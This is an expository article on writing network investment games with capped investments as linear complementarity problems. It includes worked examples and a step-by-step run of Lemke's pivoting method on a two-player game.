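# Computing Nash equilibria of network games as linear complementarity problems, and when Lemke's method is guaranteed to converge

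## Network investment games and linear complementarity problems

In a network game, each player's payoff depends on its own action and on the actions of the players linked to it. Examples include towns on the same river deciding how much to spend on cleaning the water, and firms with shared customers setting their security budgets. If each player's best choice changes linearly with its neighbours' choices, the game's equilibria, meaning the outcomes at which no player gains by changing its own action alone, are exactly the solutions of a linear complementarity problem. A standard way to solve such problems is Lemke's method, which Carlton Lemke of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute published in 1965. Like the simplex method in linear programming, it moves from corner to corner of a polyhedron. It reaches a solution on some problems, but on others it follows an unbounded edge and fails to find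 a solution even though one exists.

### The payoff model

Take n players. Player i chooses an investment x_i, anywhere from 0 up to a cap u_i, and receives the payoff

b_i x_i − x_i²/2 − x_i Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j.

If nobody else invests, the last term vanishes, leaving a parabola that peaks at x_i = b_i. So b_i is player i's stand-alone investment, the amount it would choose with no neighbours and no cap. Through the last term, each unit that player j invests lowers the return on every unit of i's own investment by G_ij, or raises it if G_ij is negative. These numbers form the influence matrix G, which need not be symmetric. One of G_ij and G_ji can be zero while the other is large.

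The diagonal entries G_ii equal 1, a convention that pays off as soon as one differentiates. Player i's marginal payoff, the gain from a little more investment, is

b_i − x_i − Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j = b_i − Σ_j G_ij x_j,

where the second sum runs over all players including i. In matrix notation it is the i-th entry of b − Gx.

Economists have used payoffs of this kind to model many situations, including peer effects, consumption externalities and oligopoly, which Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) survey in *Games Played on Networks*. The cap usually comes from the setting. For example, a student cannot study for more than twenty-four hours a day, and a firm cannot spend more than its budget.

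### Substitutes, complements and free riding

When G_ij is positive, player i wants to invest less as player j invests more, so j's investment is a strategic substitute for i's. When G_ij is negative, i wants to invest more as j invests more, so j's investment is a strategic complement to i's.

One firm's security spending can lead its neighbours to spend less or more. Miura-Ko and co-authors (2008) modelled security spending with a matrix of linear influences between organisations. In one of their examples, customers reuse the same password on several websites. If one site guards its password file well, accounts on the other sites become safer too, and those sites can spend less, which economists call free riding. But a firm's spending can also endanger its neighbours. In *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) point to "weakest target" games, in which an attacker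 goes after the firm with the lowest security. When a neighbour improves its defences, a firm becomes a more attractive target, and its natural response is to spend more.

The same split appears with public goods such as knowledge, which one person can use without leaving less for others. Farmers whose neighbours are already trying out a new seed have less reason to try it themselves. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, cite evidence of this from India during the Green Revolution, and evidence that oil companies drill fewer exploratory wells because they can learn from each other's.

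"Substitute" describes how a neighbour's investment affects a player's incentives, not whether the player benefits from it. In the quadratic payoff above, a positive G_ij means that j's investment hurts player i, whereas in a public-goods game it helps. Player i's payoff in a public-goods game is B_i(x_i + Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j) − c_i x_i, where B_i is an increasing benefit function with diminishing returns and c_i is the cost per unit. The player wants its total protection, its own investment plus what spills over from its neighbours, to reach the level b_i at which the marginal benefit equals c_i. So it invests b_i − Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j, or nothing if its neighbours already provide enough. Maximising the quadratic payoff gives the same rule, and Bramoullé and colleagues show that competition between firms that choose how much to produce of similar goods does too. Any result about equilibrium investments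 therefore carries over from one game to the others, but results about who is better off do not.

### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A player's best response is the action that maximises its payoff given the others' actions. In this model it is b_i − Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j, raised to 0 if negative and cut to u_i if above the cap. The payoff parabola has a single peak, so there is always exactly one best response. This also means that no player does better by randomising, because a player that mixes several investment levels would earn more by investing their average.

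A Nash equilibrium is a profile of actions in which every player plays a best response. Bramoullé and colleagues work out the equilibria for four players in a line, each with stand-alone investment 1 and each link carrying the same weight δ. If δ is 0.5 and the caps are too high to matter, the two end players invest 0.8 and the two middle players invest 0.4. An end player has one neighbour and invests 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, while a middle player has two and invests 1 − 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.4. The middle players invest less because they benefit from the investment of more neighbours.

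When δ rises to 0.8, there is still an equilibrium of the same shape, with investments of roughly 0.86 at the ends and 0.17 in the middle, but there are also two asymmetric ones. In each of these, a player at one end invests 1, its neighbour invests nothing, and the remaining two invest about 0.56 each. The equilibrium is unique when δ is below about 0.618, and there are three equilibria when δ is between that value and 1. Strong links thus produce corner solutions, in which some players invest nothing, and a method for computing equilibria has to work out which players those are.

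### The linear complementarity problem

Let M be a square matrix and q a vector of the same length. The linear complementarity problem LCP(q,M) asks for a vector z such that

z ≥ 0, y = q + Mz ≥ 0, and for every index i, z_i = 0 or y_i = 0.

SOL(q,M) denotes the set of solutions. The problem has no objective function. The first two conditions are linear inequalities, and all the difficulty comes from the third, which requires at least one of z_i and y_i to be zero for each i. Since no entry of z or y is negative, the third condition is equivalent to z'y = 0.

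With one variable the problem reduces to school algebra. Given two numbers q and m, find z ≥ 0 with q + mz ≥ 0 and either z = 0 or q + mz = 0. The choice z = 0 works exactly when q ≥ 0. A positive z works exactly when q + mz = 0, which for m ≠ 0 means z = −q/m, and that number has to be positive. If m = 0, a positive z works only when q = 0, and then any positive z will do. This covers every case:

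| | q > 0 | q = 0 | q < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m > 0 | z = 0 | z = 0 | z = −q/m |
| m = 0 | z = 0 | every z ≥ 0 | no solution |
| m < 0 | z = 0 and z = −q/m | z = 0 | no solution |

Most of what can happen in larger problems already happens here, since there may be one solution, several, infinitely many or none. There is exactly one solution for every q when m is positive, but the number of solutions depends on q when m is negative.

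### Why a best response has this form

Consider a player with no cap, or with one so high that it never matters. If the player invests a positive amount, its marginal payoff must be zero, since otherwise it could gain by moving a little up or down. If it invests nothing, its marginal payoff must be zero or negative, since otherwise it would start investing. Now let y_i be the marginal payoff with its sign reversed:

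y_i = −b_i + Σ_j G_ij x_j.

For a player at zero, y_i is what it would lose per unit if it began to invest. The two cases together give x_i ≥ 0, y_i ≥ 0, and x_i = 0 or y_i = 0. The payoff is a single-peaked parabola in x_i, so these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. Together, the conditions for all players form LCP(−b,G). Naghizadeh and Liu state this equivalence for public-goods games on networks. Their G has a zero diagonal, so their I + G is the influence matrix G here.

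A single player's problem corresponds to the top row of the table. With the neighbours' investments fixed, the player's best response is the unique solution for m = 1 and q equal to −b_i plus the neighbours' weighted investments. Difficulty arises when each player's q depends on the other players' z.

A cap on investment adds a second complementarity condition for each player. At equilibrium, a player's marginal payoff can be positive only if its investment is at the cap. This condition requires an extra variable per player, which the next section introduces.

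In a two-player game from Naghizadeh and Liu, both stand-alone investments are 1 and both influences, G_12 and G_21, are 2. Complementarity requires each player to invest zero or have y_i = 0, so there are four cases to check.

- Neither invests. Then y_1 = y_2 = −1, which breaks the inequality. Both would want to start.
- Only player 1 invests. Then x_1 = 1 and y_2 = −1 + 2 = 1, so player 2 is content at zero. This is an equilibrium.
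- Only player 2 invests. By symmetry this is an equilibrium as well.
- Both invest. Then x_1 + 2x_2 = 1 and 2x_1 + x_2 = 1, which gives x_1 = x_2 = 1/3, a third equilibrium.

Once the pattern is known, finding the equilibrium only requires solving a system of linear equations. But n players have 2^n patterns, which is more than a thousand trillion for fifty players. Bramoullé and colleagues give an algorithm that lists every equilibrium. This necessarily takes exponential time in the worst case, because the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players. To find just one equilibrium, we would like to search the patterns in a more efficient order.

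### Origins in the 1960s

Linear complementarity problems and Lemke's method both grew out of work on other questions. Nash introduced the equilibrium concept in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, a note dated November 1949, but his 1951 existence proof relied on a fixed-point theorem that gives no way to compute an equilibrium. In 1964 Lemke and Howson gave a constructive proof for two-player games with finitely many strategies. Their proof also serves as an algorithm and shows that, barring ties, the number of equilibria is finite and odd. In *Bimatrix Equilibrium Points and Mathematical Programming*, Lemke (1965) extended the argument to a much wider range of matrices M and vectors q by adding an artificial variable that provides a starting point. Cottle and Dantzig (1967) then put linear programs, quadratic programs and two-player games into the single form w = q + Mz in *Complementary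 Pivot Theory of Mathematical Programming*, which appeared in a journal the following year. They called this form the "Fundamental Problem", a name that didn't last. According to *Richard Cottle*, a Stanford University biographical page, the subject had been called the "composite problem" when Cottle wrote a doctoral dissertation on it at Berkeley. Cottle later suggested "complementarity problem", and a joint paper with Habetler and Lemke introduced the term.

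### Existence without a recipe

Without caps, an equilibrium may not exist. If both influences in the two-player game change from 2 to −2, each player wants to invest 1 plus twice what the other invests. Starting from zero, their investments rise to 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that a game of pure complements has an equilibrium for every choice of b exactly when the spectral radius of the off-diagonal part of G, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. In this example the spectral radius is 2. Games of pure substitutes always have an equilibrium, because no player invests more than it would alone, which keeps investments bounded even without caps. *United We Fall* (2024) applies both results to games played on several network layers at once.

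Every investment game with capped investments has a Nash equilibrium. The map from each investment profile to the profile of best responses to it is continuous and takes the box of allowed investments into itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. A fixed point is a profile that is its own best response, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Bramoullé and Kranton give this argument and note that it also holds for one-way links. In the runaway example with a cap of 5, both players end up investing 5.

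The theorem doesn't locate the equilibrium. One way to look for it is to let the players take turns, each moving to its best response. This is promising when influence is mutual, with G_ij = G_ji for all i and j. Bramoullé and Kranton use the function b'x − x'Gx/2, which then changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its investment. Each move that improves a player's payoff therefore raises this function, so play can't cycle.

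When influence is one-way or lopsided, players who take turns choosing their best responses can cycle forever without reaching an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 is an inventor and player 2 an imitator, with b = (5, 0), G_12 = 2, G_21 = −2 and caps of 10. The imitator wants to invest twice what the inventor does, and the inventor cuts back by two units for each unit the imitator invests. If both start at zero and the inventor moves first, the inventor invests 5 and the imitator 10. The inventor then drops to 0, the imitator follows, and the cycle repeats forever. In the game's only equilibrium, the inventor invests 1 and the imitator 2, since 5 − 2 × 2 = 1 and 2 × 1 = 2.

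Lemke's method follows a path from corner to corner of the region defined by the inequalities, rather than imitating the players. Barring ties, it never visits the same corner twice, so it must eventually stop, but it may stop without finding a solution. Cottle and Dantzig give a four-variable problem that has a solution, but on which a closely related version of the method stops without finding it. A capped investment game always has an equilibrium. What must be true of G and the caps to guarantee that the method reaches one?

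## Writing capped best responses as a linear complementarity problem

Lemke's method takes a matrix M and a vector q, so the first step is to write the caps into M and q. Without caps, as in the security-spending model of Miura-Ko and co-authors, the equilibria solve LCP(−b,G), where y = Gx − b is the marginal payoff with its sign reversed. With caps, an equilibrium may not solve LCP(−b,G), because a player at its cap can still have a positive marginal payoff. Its y_i is then negative, but LCP(−b,G) requires y_i ≥ 0.

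### One extra variable per player

The repair is to give each player a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0 that absorbs the marginal payoff left over at the cap. Add it to y_i and call the result v_i:

v_i = Σ_j G_ij x_j − b_i + λ_i.

With a large enough λ_i, v_i can always be non-negative, so something has to stop players from using the multiplier when they have no right to it. That is the job of the slack s_i = u_i − x_i, the room left below the cap. The multiplier may be positive only when the slack is zero. Each player therefore has two complementarity conditions:

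x_i ≥ 0, v_i ≥ 0, and x_i = 0 or v_i = 0;

λ_i ≥ 0, s_i ≥ 0, and λ_i = 0 or s_i = 0.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of the player's maximisation problem, where v_i is the multiplier of the constraint x_i ≥ 0 and λ_i the multiplier of x_i ≤ u_i. When the payoff is concave and the constraints are linear, the conditions hold if and only if x_i is a maximiser. Passacantando and Raciti write out the same system for a game with caps in *A variational inequality approach to a class of network games*.

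Everything in the two conditions is linear, so they fit the standard form. Stack the unknowns as z = (x,λ) and set

q = (−b, u), M = [[G, I], [−I, 0]],

where I is the n × n identity matrix. Then q + Mz has the upper half −b + Gx + λ = v and the lower half u − x = s. The capped game has become LCP(q,M) with 2n variables instead of n. The sizes of the caps appear only in q, and M depends on the influence matrix alone.

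### Why the two descriptions agree

Let r_i = b_i − Σ_{j≠i} G_ij x_j be player i's target, the amount it would invest, given its neighbours' investments, if it could choose any real number. A profile x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when x_i = min(u_i, max(0, r_i)) for every player. The claim is that this condition holds if and only if some λ makes (x,λ) a solution of LCP(q,M). Assume every cap u_i is positive. Because G_ii = 1, the definition of v_i simplifies to v_i = x_i − r_i + λ_i.

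Suppose first that x is an equilibrium. Choose λ_i = max(0, r_i − u_i) and read off the other quantities:

| Target | x_i | λ_i | v_i | s_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_i ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | −r_i | u_i |
| 0 < r_i < u_i | r_i | 0 | 0 | u_i − r_i |
| r_i ≥ u_i | u_i | r_i − u_i | 0 | 0 |

No entry is negative, and in every row x_i or v_i is zero and λ_i or s_i is zero. So (x,λ) solves the LCP.

Now suppose that (x,λ) solves the LCP. If λ_i > 0, the slack must be zero, so x_i = u_i. Since u_i > 0, complementarity gives v_i = 0 and hence r_i = u_i + λ_i. The target is above the cap and the player is at its cap, as the best response requires. If λ_i = 0, then v_i = x_i − r_i. When x_i > 0, v_i = 0, so x_i = r_i, which lies between 0 and the cap. When x_i = 0, v_i ≥ 0 gives r_i ≤ 0. Both cases agree with the best response.

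The second half of the argument also shows that λ_i must equal max(0, r_i − u_i). Each equilibrium therefore has exactly one multiplier vector, so equilibria and LCP solutions correspond one to one.

An LCP with 2n variables has 4^n patterns of zeros, but a player with a positive cap can't have x_i = 0 and s_i = 0 at once. That leaves three patterns per player, one for each row of the table, so an exhaustive search would cover 3^n cases.

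### Game A

Take two players whose investments are strong substitutes:

G = [[1, 2], [2, 1]], b = (4, 3), u = (3, 2.5).

The targets are r_1 = 4 − 2x_2 and r_2 = 3 − 2x_1. Both stand-alone investments are above the caps, so each player would hit its cap if the other stayed out. The LCP has four rows:

v_1 = −4 + x_1 + 2x_2 + λ_1

v_2 = −3 + 2x_1 + x_2 + λ_2

s_1 = 3 − x_1

s_2 = 2.5 − x_2

It has three solutions:

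| x | λ | v | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 2.5) |
| (0, 2.5) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (2/3, 5/3) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (7/3, 5/6) |

The first solution can be checked by substituting x = (3, 0) and λ = (1, 0) into the rows, which gives v_1 = −4 + 3 + 0 + 1 = 0 and v_2 = −3 + 6 + 0 + 0 = 3, with slacks 0 and 2.5. Player 1 is at its cap and would gain 1 per unit if the cap rose slightly. Player 2 invests nothing and would lose 3 per unit, at the margin, if it started to invest. In the second solution, player 1 invests nothing and player 2 is at its cap, where its marginal payoff is 0.5. In the third, both players invest amounts strictly between zero and their caps, and the investments solve x_1 + 2x_2 = 4 and 2x_1 + x_2 = 3.

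There are no other solutions. If player 1 invests nothing, player 2's target is 3 and it invests 2.5, which is the second solution. If player 1 invests 3, player 2's target is −3 and it invests nothing, which is the first. If player 1 invests an amount strictly between 0 and 3, that amount equals 4 − 2x_2, so x_2 lies between 0.5 and 2. Player 2 is then also strictly between its bounds, and the two linear equations have a single solution.

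Without caps the game would also have three equilibria, at (4, 0), (0, 3) and (2/3, 5/3). The caps here only lower the active player's investment in the first two. A tighter cap can eliminate equilibria. If player 2 may invest at most 1.5, it can no longer keep player 1 from investing, because player 1's target against 1.5 is 1, and against an investment of 1 player 2 wants only 1. The equilibrium where both invest needs 5/3 from player 2, so it is also impossible, and only (3, 0) remains.

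### Saturated responses

Many authors skip the multipliers and work directly with the formula x_i = min(u_i, max(0, r_i)). Massai, Como and Fagnani (2019), in *Equilibria and Systemic Risk in Saturated Networks*, call this a linear response with saturation, since it is linear between the bounds 0 and u_i. By the equivalence just proved, their equilibria are the solutions of LCP(q,M). They study only complements, the case in which no off-diagonal entry of G is positive.

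Their other application is a model of bank debts that goes back to Eisenberg and Noe. Each bank i owes a fixed total u_i and pays what it can out of its outside assets and the payments it receives from other banks. Its payment is at least 0 and at most u_i, so the payments satisfy the same formula, with b_i equal to outside assets minus debts to senior creditors, and −G_ij equal to the share of bank j's payments that goes to bank i. The multiplier λ_i is the money left in bank i after it has paid everyone. The LCP can have infinitely many solutions. For example, if two banks owe each other 1 and have no other assets or debts, any equal payments from 0 to 1 satisfy the formula.

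With complements, the caps also make a simple method work. Massai and colleagues start every player at zero and repeatedly let all players best-respond at the same time. Investments only rise and the caps bound them, so they converge to the smallest equilibrium. Starting from the caps, investments fall to the largest equilibrium. In Game A, the same procedure cycles. From (0, 0) both players jump to their caps, (3, 2.5), where both players' best response is zero, so they return to (0, 0).

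The signs of the multipliers can also guide a search for the equilibrium. *Network games with bounded strategies* (Passacantando, 2024) presents an algorithm that does this for symmetric networks of complements. Suppose two players have b = (4, 1), caps of 3 and G_12 = G_21 = −0.5. Without the caps, the linear equations give investments of 6 and 4, so the algorithm sets both players to 3. The multipliers are then 4 + 1.5 − 3 = 2.5 and 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5. Player 2's multiplier is negative because it would rather invest less than 3. It wanted 4 only because player 1 was investing 6. The algorithm releases player 2 from its cap, and player 2 invests 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Player 1's multiplier is now 2.25, still positive, so (3, 2.5) is the equilibrium. Releasing a player lowers its investment and so, with complements, lowers everyone else's targets. No released player has to return to its cap, and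 the algorithm needs at most n rounds when the spectral radius of the off-diagonal part of G is below 1. On random networks of 10 to 10,000 players, Passacantando solved between two and five linear systems on average. The argument fails for substitutes, because releasing one player raises the targets of others.

Two other equivalent forms are common. One keeps n variables and makes the sign of w = Gx − b depend on where x_i lies: w_i ≥ 0 if x_i = 0, w_i ≤ 0 if x_i = u_i, and w_i = 0 in between. The same problem arises in simulations of colliding objects, with friction forces in place of investments, and *Sparsity Exploitation of Accelerated Modulus-Based Gauss-Seidel Method for Interactive Rigid Body Simulations* (2019) calls it a "boxed LCP". Splitting w_i into its positive part v_i and its negative part λ_i turns the boxed LCP back into LCP(q,M). The other form, used by Passacantando and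 Raciti, is a variational inequality: find x* in the box of allowed investments such that (Gx* − b)'(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in the box.

Each player can also be represented by a single signed number, its target r_i, since the table above recovers x_i, λ_i, v_i and s_i from it. The best response is (|r_i| − |r_i − u_i| + u_i)/2, so finding an equilibrium amounts to solving n equations with absolute values. *Projection-Based and Modulus-Based Equivalent Reformulations of the Linear Complementarity Problem* (2026) reviews iterative methods that similarly replace each complementary pair in any LCP with one signed variable.

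### Payoffs that lead to the same problem

The equivalence proof used only the best-response formula, so any payoff that produces this formula leads to the same LCP, sometimes after a change of scale. For example, *Analysis of Equilibria and Strategic Interaction in Complex Networks* (2011) describes firms that sell related goods. Firm i has a unit cost of d and receives a price of a − β(x_i + 2δ Σ x_j), where the sum is over the rivals linked to it. Its marginal profit is a − d − 2βx_i − 2βδ Σ x_j. Dividing by 2β gives a stand-alone output of (a − d)/(2β) and an influence of δ for each linked rival. If the firm has limited capacity, its cap is that capacity, and its marginal profit there is 2βλ_i.

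In Passacantando and Raciti's game, a player's neighbours encourage its effort, while congestion from the effort of everyone in the network, neighbours included, discourages it. In their three-player example, two players are linked only to a third, and each player's marginal payoff is 1 minus 7 times its own effort, minus each neighbour's effort, minus 3 times each non-neighbour's effort. Dividing by 7 gives the standard form, with b_i = 1/7 and influences of 1/7 from neighbours and 3/7 from non-neighbours. The middle player's equilibrium effort is 2/17 and the others' is 3/34, far below their caps of 1.

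For the public-goods payoff B_i(T_i) − c_i x_i, where T_i = Σ_j G_ij x_j is total protection, the marginal payoff B_i'(T_i) − c_i is usually not linear, so the KKT conditions are not an LCP. But the marginal payoff is positive when T_i is below b_i and negative when T_i is above it, just like b_i − T_i. Complementarity depends only on these signs, so one can replace the marginal payoff with b_i − T_i and get LCP(q,M). The multiplier λ_i then measures how far the player's protection at its cap falls short of b_i, rather than the marginal payoff there. For example, suppose the players of Game A have the benefit function 1 − e^(−T), which Naghizadeh and Liu use in an example, and unit costs of e^(−4) and e^(−3). The equilibria are the same as before, and at (3, 0) player 1's multiplier is still 1, but its marginal payoff is e^(−3) − e^(−4), or about 0.03.

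More generally, Massai and colleagues allow any payoff φ_i(x_i − r_i) in which φ_i(t) increases up to t = 0 and decreases afterwards, even if it isn't concave. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, give one such example. With no bounds on actions, the payoff e^(x_i)(r_i + 1 − x_i) has its only peak at x_i = r_i, so the best response is exactly the linear one. Dividing by e^(r_i), which player i can't influence, puts the payoff in the form that Massai and colleagues allow, with φ_i(t) = e^t(1 − t), so it gives the same saturated response when a cap applies.

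Unlike the quadratic payoff, this one lacks a property that Root and Sadler call midpoint indifference. Under this property, a player whose best responses to two different profiles are 0 and 2 is indifferent between 0 and 2 against the profile halfway between them. A quadratic player is indifferent because both actions are the same distance from the target of 1. The exponential player strongly prefers 0, since φ_i(−1) is about 0.74 and φ_i(1) is zero. The difference matters for inferring payoffs from behaviour, but it doesn't affect the pure equilibria. It does affect randomising, because the argument that no player gains by mixing investment levels relied on concavity. When payoffs aren't concave, LCP(q,M) describes the pure equilibria.

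### One budget for several investments

A firm usually doesn't have a separate limit for each of its projects. It has a single budget that it divides among them. Let player i choose several investments x_ik whose sum may not exceed U_i. All of them now share one multiplier λ_i, and one slack, s_i = U_i − Σ_k x_ik, replaces the separate slacks. If E is the matrix with one row per player and a 1 in the columns of that player's own investments, the conditions are

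v = −b + Gx + E'λ, s = U − Ex,

so that M = [[G, E'], [−E, 0]]. Here G has a row and a column for every investment. If each player has only one investment, E is the identity matrix and the earlier form returns. To combine a budget with separate caps, add the caps as further rows of E. The only new requirement is that each player's payoff be concave in all its own investments together, so that the KKT conditions still guarantee a maximum. Interdiction games, in which a player spreads a budget over the links of a network, have this form.

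Player i's investments share the multiplier λ_i. When they don't affect each other, the player invests x_ik = max(0, r_ik − λ_i) in each, where λ_i is the smallest nonnegative value that keeps the total within the budget. With targets r_ik of 4 and 3 and a budget of 5, λ_i = 1 and the player invests 3 and 2. With a budget of 0.5, λ_i = 3.5 and the player puts the whole budget into the first project. A cap on one investment leaves the others unchanged, whereas a budget can reduce an investment to zero because another has a higher target.

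The construction depends on each player having its own budget. Suppose two players with stand-alone investments of 4 and 3, and no influence on each other, share a budget of 5. Any split from (4, 1) to (2, 3) is then an equilibrium, because each player takes what the other has left and neither wants to give any back. Passacantando treats this as a generalised Nash problem, in which one player's choices determine which actions are open to another. Giving both players the same multiplier still yields an LCP, but it finds only the equilibrium (3, 2). In *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games*, Fixary, Castera and Laraki (2026) give players individual budgets, but each investment is a joint activity that uses up the budget of every member of the group. The set of feasible profiles is therefore not a product of separate sets, one for each interaction. They replace Nash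 equilibrium with a stability condition, under which any member can reduce a joint activity but all must agree to increase it, and prove that a stable network exists when payoffs are continuous and have a single peak or plateau in each activity.

### Where the linear form breaks

If best responses are curved, the equilibrium problem is not an LCP. Root and Sadler list several recent models in which a player's marginal payoff contains ψ(Σ_j g_ij x_j), where ψ is an increasing function and g_ij measures how strongly j's action encourages i's. If ψ flattens out, a tenth hard-working friend encourages a student less than the first did. The best response before saturation is b_i + ψ(Σ_j g_ij x_j), so v is no longer a linear function of x and λ. The equilibrium conditions then form a nonlinear complementarity problem, which *Causal Inference in Network Economics* (2021) defines as finding x ≥ 0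 with F(x) ≥ 0 and F(x)'x = 0 for a general function F. The LCP is the special case in which F is linear plus a constant. Brouwer's theorem still gives an equilibrium if the caps are finite, but Lemke's method moves along the straight edges of a polyhedron, and here the region has curved boundaries. Root and Sadler cite empirical work which found that estimates based on linear peer effects can lead to serious policy errors when the true effects are curved.

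If investments are all-or-nothing, there is no marginal condition to write down, and an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose player i must choose between 0 and u_i, because half a firewall is useless. With the quadratic payoff, investing earns u_i r_i − u_i²/2, so the player invests when its target r_i is at least half its cap u_i. In the example of the inventor and the imitator, with b = (5, 0), G_12 = 2 and G_21 = −2, the equilibrium in fractional amounts is still (1, 2) if we lower their caps from 10 to 4. But if both must choose 0 or 4, the inventor invests only when the imitator doesn't, and the imitator invests only when the inventor does, so no pair of choices is stable.

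Randomising rescues this example. If the inventor invests with probability 1/4 and the imitator with probability 3/8, both are indifferent. These probabilities again solve a boxed LCP, since a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probability and its incentive to invest is linear in the others'. The diagonal of the matrix is now zero, however, because a player's own probability has no effect on its incentive to invest. If mixed strategies make no sense in the application, one needs other tools. *Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2025)

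 treats games in which each player's best response is itself an integer program, such as choosing which items to pack under a weight limit. The method in that paper searches for a pure equilibrium by splitting the possibilities into branches and adding constraints that cut off points that can't be equilibria.

Some yes-or-no games do have an exact LCP. *Stochastic Multi-Player Competitive Games in Discrete Time* (Guo and Rutkowski, 2014) studies firms that choose between a safe strategy with a fixed value X_i and a risky one whose value depends on what the others do. When a group of firms plays safe, their gains or losses from doing so spread to the other firms in proportions fixed by a matrix. If that matrix is a P-matrix, a set of choices is an equilibrium exactly when it corresponds to a solution of an LCP. Each firm has a pair of continuous variables in the LCP, and its choice determines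 which one is zero. The amount by which the firm's value exceeds X_i is zero if it plays safe, and the weight with which its choice affects everyone's values is zero if it takes the risk.

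## Lemke's method, pivot by pivot

The simplest candidate solution of LCP(q,M) is z = 0, which in a capped investment game means that nobody invests and every multiplier is zero. Then y = q = (−b, u). The complementarity conditions hold, but v_i = −b_i is negative for every player with a positive stand-alone investment. Lemke's method adds one extra variable to make the negative entries nonnegative, then tries to bring that variable back to zero while keeping the complementarity conditions satisfied at every step.

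### The artificial variable

The extra variable is a single number z0 ≥ 0, the artificial variable, which enters each row with a weight d_i:

y = q + Mz + d z0.

The weights form the covering vector d. Lemke used a vector of ones. Adler and Verma (2013), in *A direct reduction of PPAD Lemke-verified linear complementarity problems to bimatrix games*, describe the method for any positive d. When z0 = 0, the extra term vanishes, so any point that satisfies the inequalities and the complementarity conditions solves the original LCP.

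The method starts with z = 0 and z0 large enough that every y_i is positive. Such points form an unbounded edge called the primary ray. The method follows this ray by lowering z0 until some y_i reaches zero, which happens when z0 equals the largest of the ratios −q_i/d_i. If q has no negative entry, z = 0 is already a solution.

In an investment game, z0 also has an economic meaning. With d = (1,…,1) the rows read

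v_i = Σ_j G_ij x_j − (b_i − z0) + λ_i

s_i = (u_i + z0) − x_i

These are the rows of another capped game, in which each player pays a tax of z0 on every unit it invests and has a cap that is z0 higher. So every point on the method's path is a Nash equilibrium of such a game. The method starts with a tax so high that nobody invests and follows the equilibrium as the tax changes. If the tax reaches zero, the method has found an equilibrium of the original game.

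### One step of the method

Suppose the LCP has m rows (m = 2n for a capped game with n players). The augmented system then has 2m + 1 variables, namely the m entries of z, the m entries of y, and z0. At a vertex (corner) of the polyhedron, m + 1 of them, called nonbasic, are set to zero, and the equations determine the other m, called basic. We can rewrite the equations so that each basic variable stands alone on the left, with a constant and the nonbasic variables on the right. The constants are then the current values of the basic variables.

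A pivot moves from one vertex to the next by swapping a nonbasic variable with a basic one. The nonbasic variable, called the entering variable, increases from zero while the other nonbasic variables stay at zero. Each basic variable then changes at a constant rate, which is the entering variable's coefficient in that basic variable's row. If the coefficient is negative, the basic variable reaches zero when the entering variable equals the row's constant divided by the coefficient's absolute value. The basic variable with the smallest such ratio reaches zero first and leaves the basis. This comparison is called the ratio test. To prepare for the next pivot, we solve the leaving variable's row for the entering variable and substitute the result into the other rows.

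In Lemke's method, the complement of the variable that just left the basis enters next. There is no objective to improve, unlike in the simplex method, where many variables may be candidates to enter. While z0 is positive, it takes up one of the m places in the basis, so the m pairs (z_i, y_i) share the remaining m − 1. No pair can fill two places, because both of its members would then be positive, violating complementarity. Exactly one pair therefore has both members at zero. Raising either of these two keeps the complementarity conditions, while raising any other nonbasic variable would break them, since its partner is positive. One of the two has just left the basis, and raising it again would retrace the last edge, so the other must enter.

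### The run on Game A

With d = (1,1,1,1) the augmented system for Game A is

v1 = −4 + x1 + 2x2 + λ1 + z0

v2 = −3 + 2x1 + x2 + λ2 + z0

s1 = 3 − x1 + z0

s2 = 2.5 − x2 + z0

The most negative constant is −4, so the method comes down the primary ray to z0 = 4, where v1 is zero. This first swap brings z0 into the basis and takes v1 out. Solving the first row for z0 and substituting gives

z0 = 4 − x1 − 2x2 − λ1 + v1

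v2 = 1 + x1 − x2 − λ1 + λ2 + v1

s1 = 7 − 2x1 − 2x2 − λ1 + v1

s2 = 6.5 − x1 − 3x2 − λ1 + v1

Since v1 left, its complement x1 enters. As x1 rises, v2 rises too and sets no limit. The variable z0 would reach zero at x1 = 4, s1 at 7/2 = 3.5 and s2 at 6.5. The smallest ratio is 3.5, so s1 leaves:

x1 = 3.5 − x2 − 0.5λ1 + 0.5v1 − 0.5s1

z0 = 0.5 − x2 − 0.5λ1 + 0.5v1 + 0.5s1

v2 = 4.5 − 2x2 − 1.5λ1 + λ2 + 1.5v1 − 0.5s1

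s2 = 3 − 2x2 − 0.5λ1 + 0.5v1 + 0.5s1

The complement of s1 is λ1, which enters now. The ratios are 7 for x1, 1 for z0, 3 for v2 and 6 for s2, so z0 leaves at λ1 = 1:

λ1 = 1 − 2x2 + v1 + s1 − 2z0

x1 = 3 − s1 + z0

v2 = 3 + x2 + λ2 − 2s1 + 3z0

s2 = 2.5 − x2 + z0

The artificial variable is now nonbasic and hence zero, and the constants give the solution: x = (3, 0) and λ = (1, 0), with v2 = 3 and s2 = 2.5. The method passed through three vertices:

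| Vertex | x1 | x2 | λ1 | λ2 | z0 | v1 | v2 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the primary ray | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 6.5 |
| After x1 enters | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 3 |
| After λ1 enters | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |

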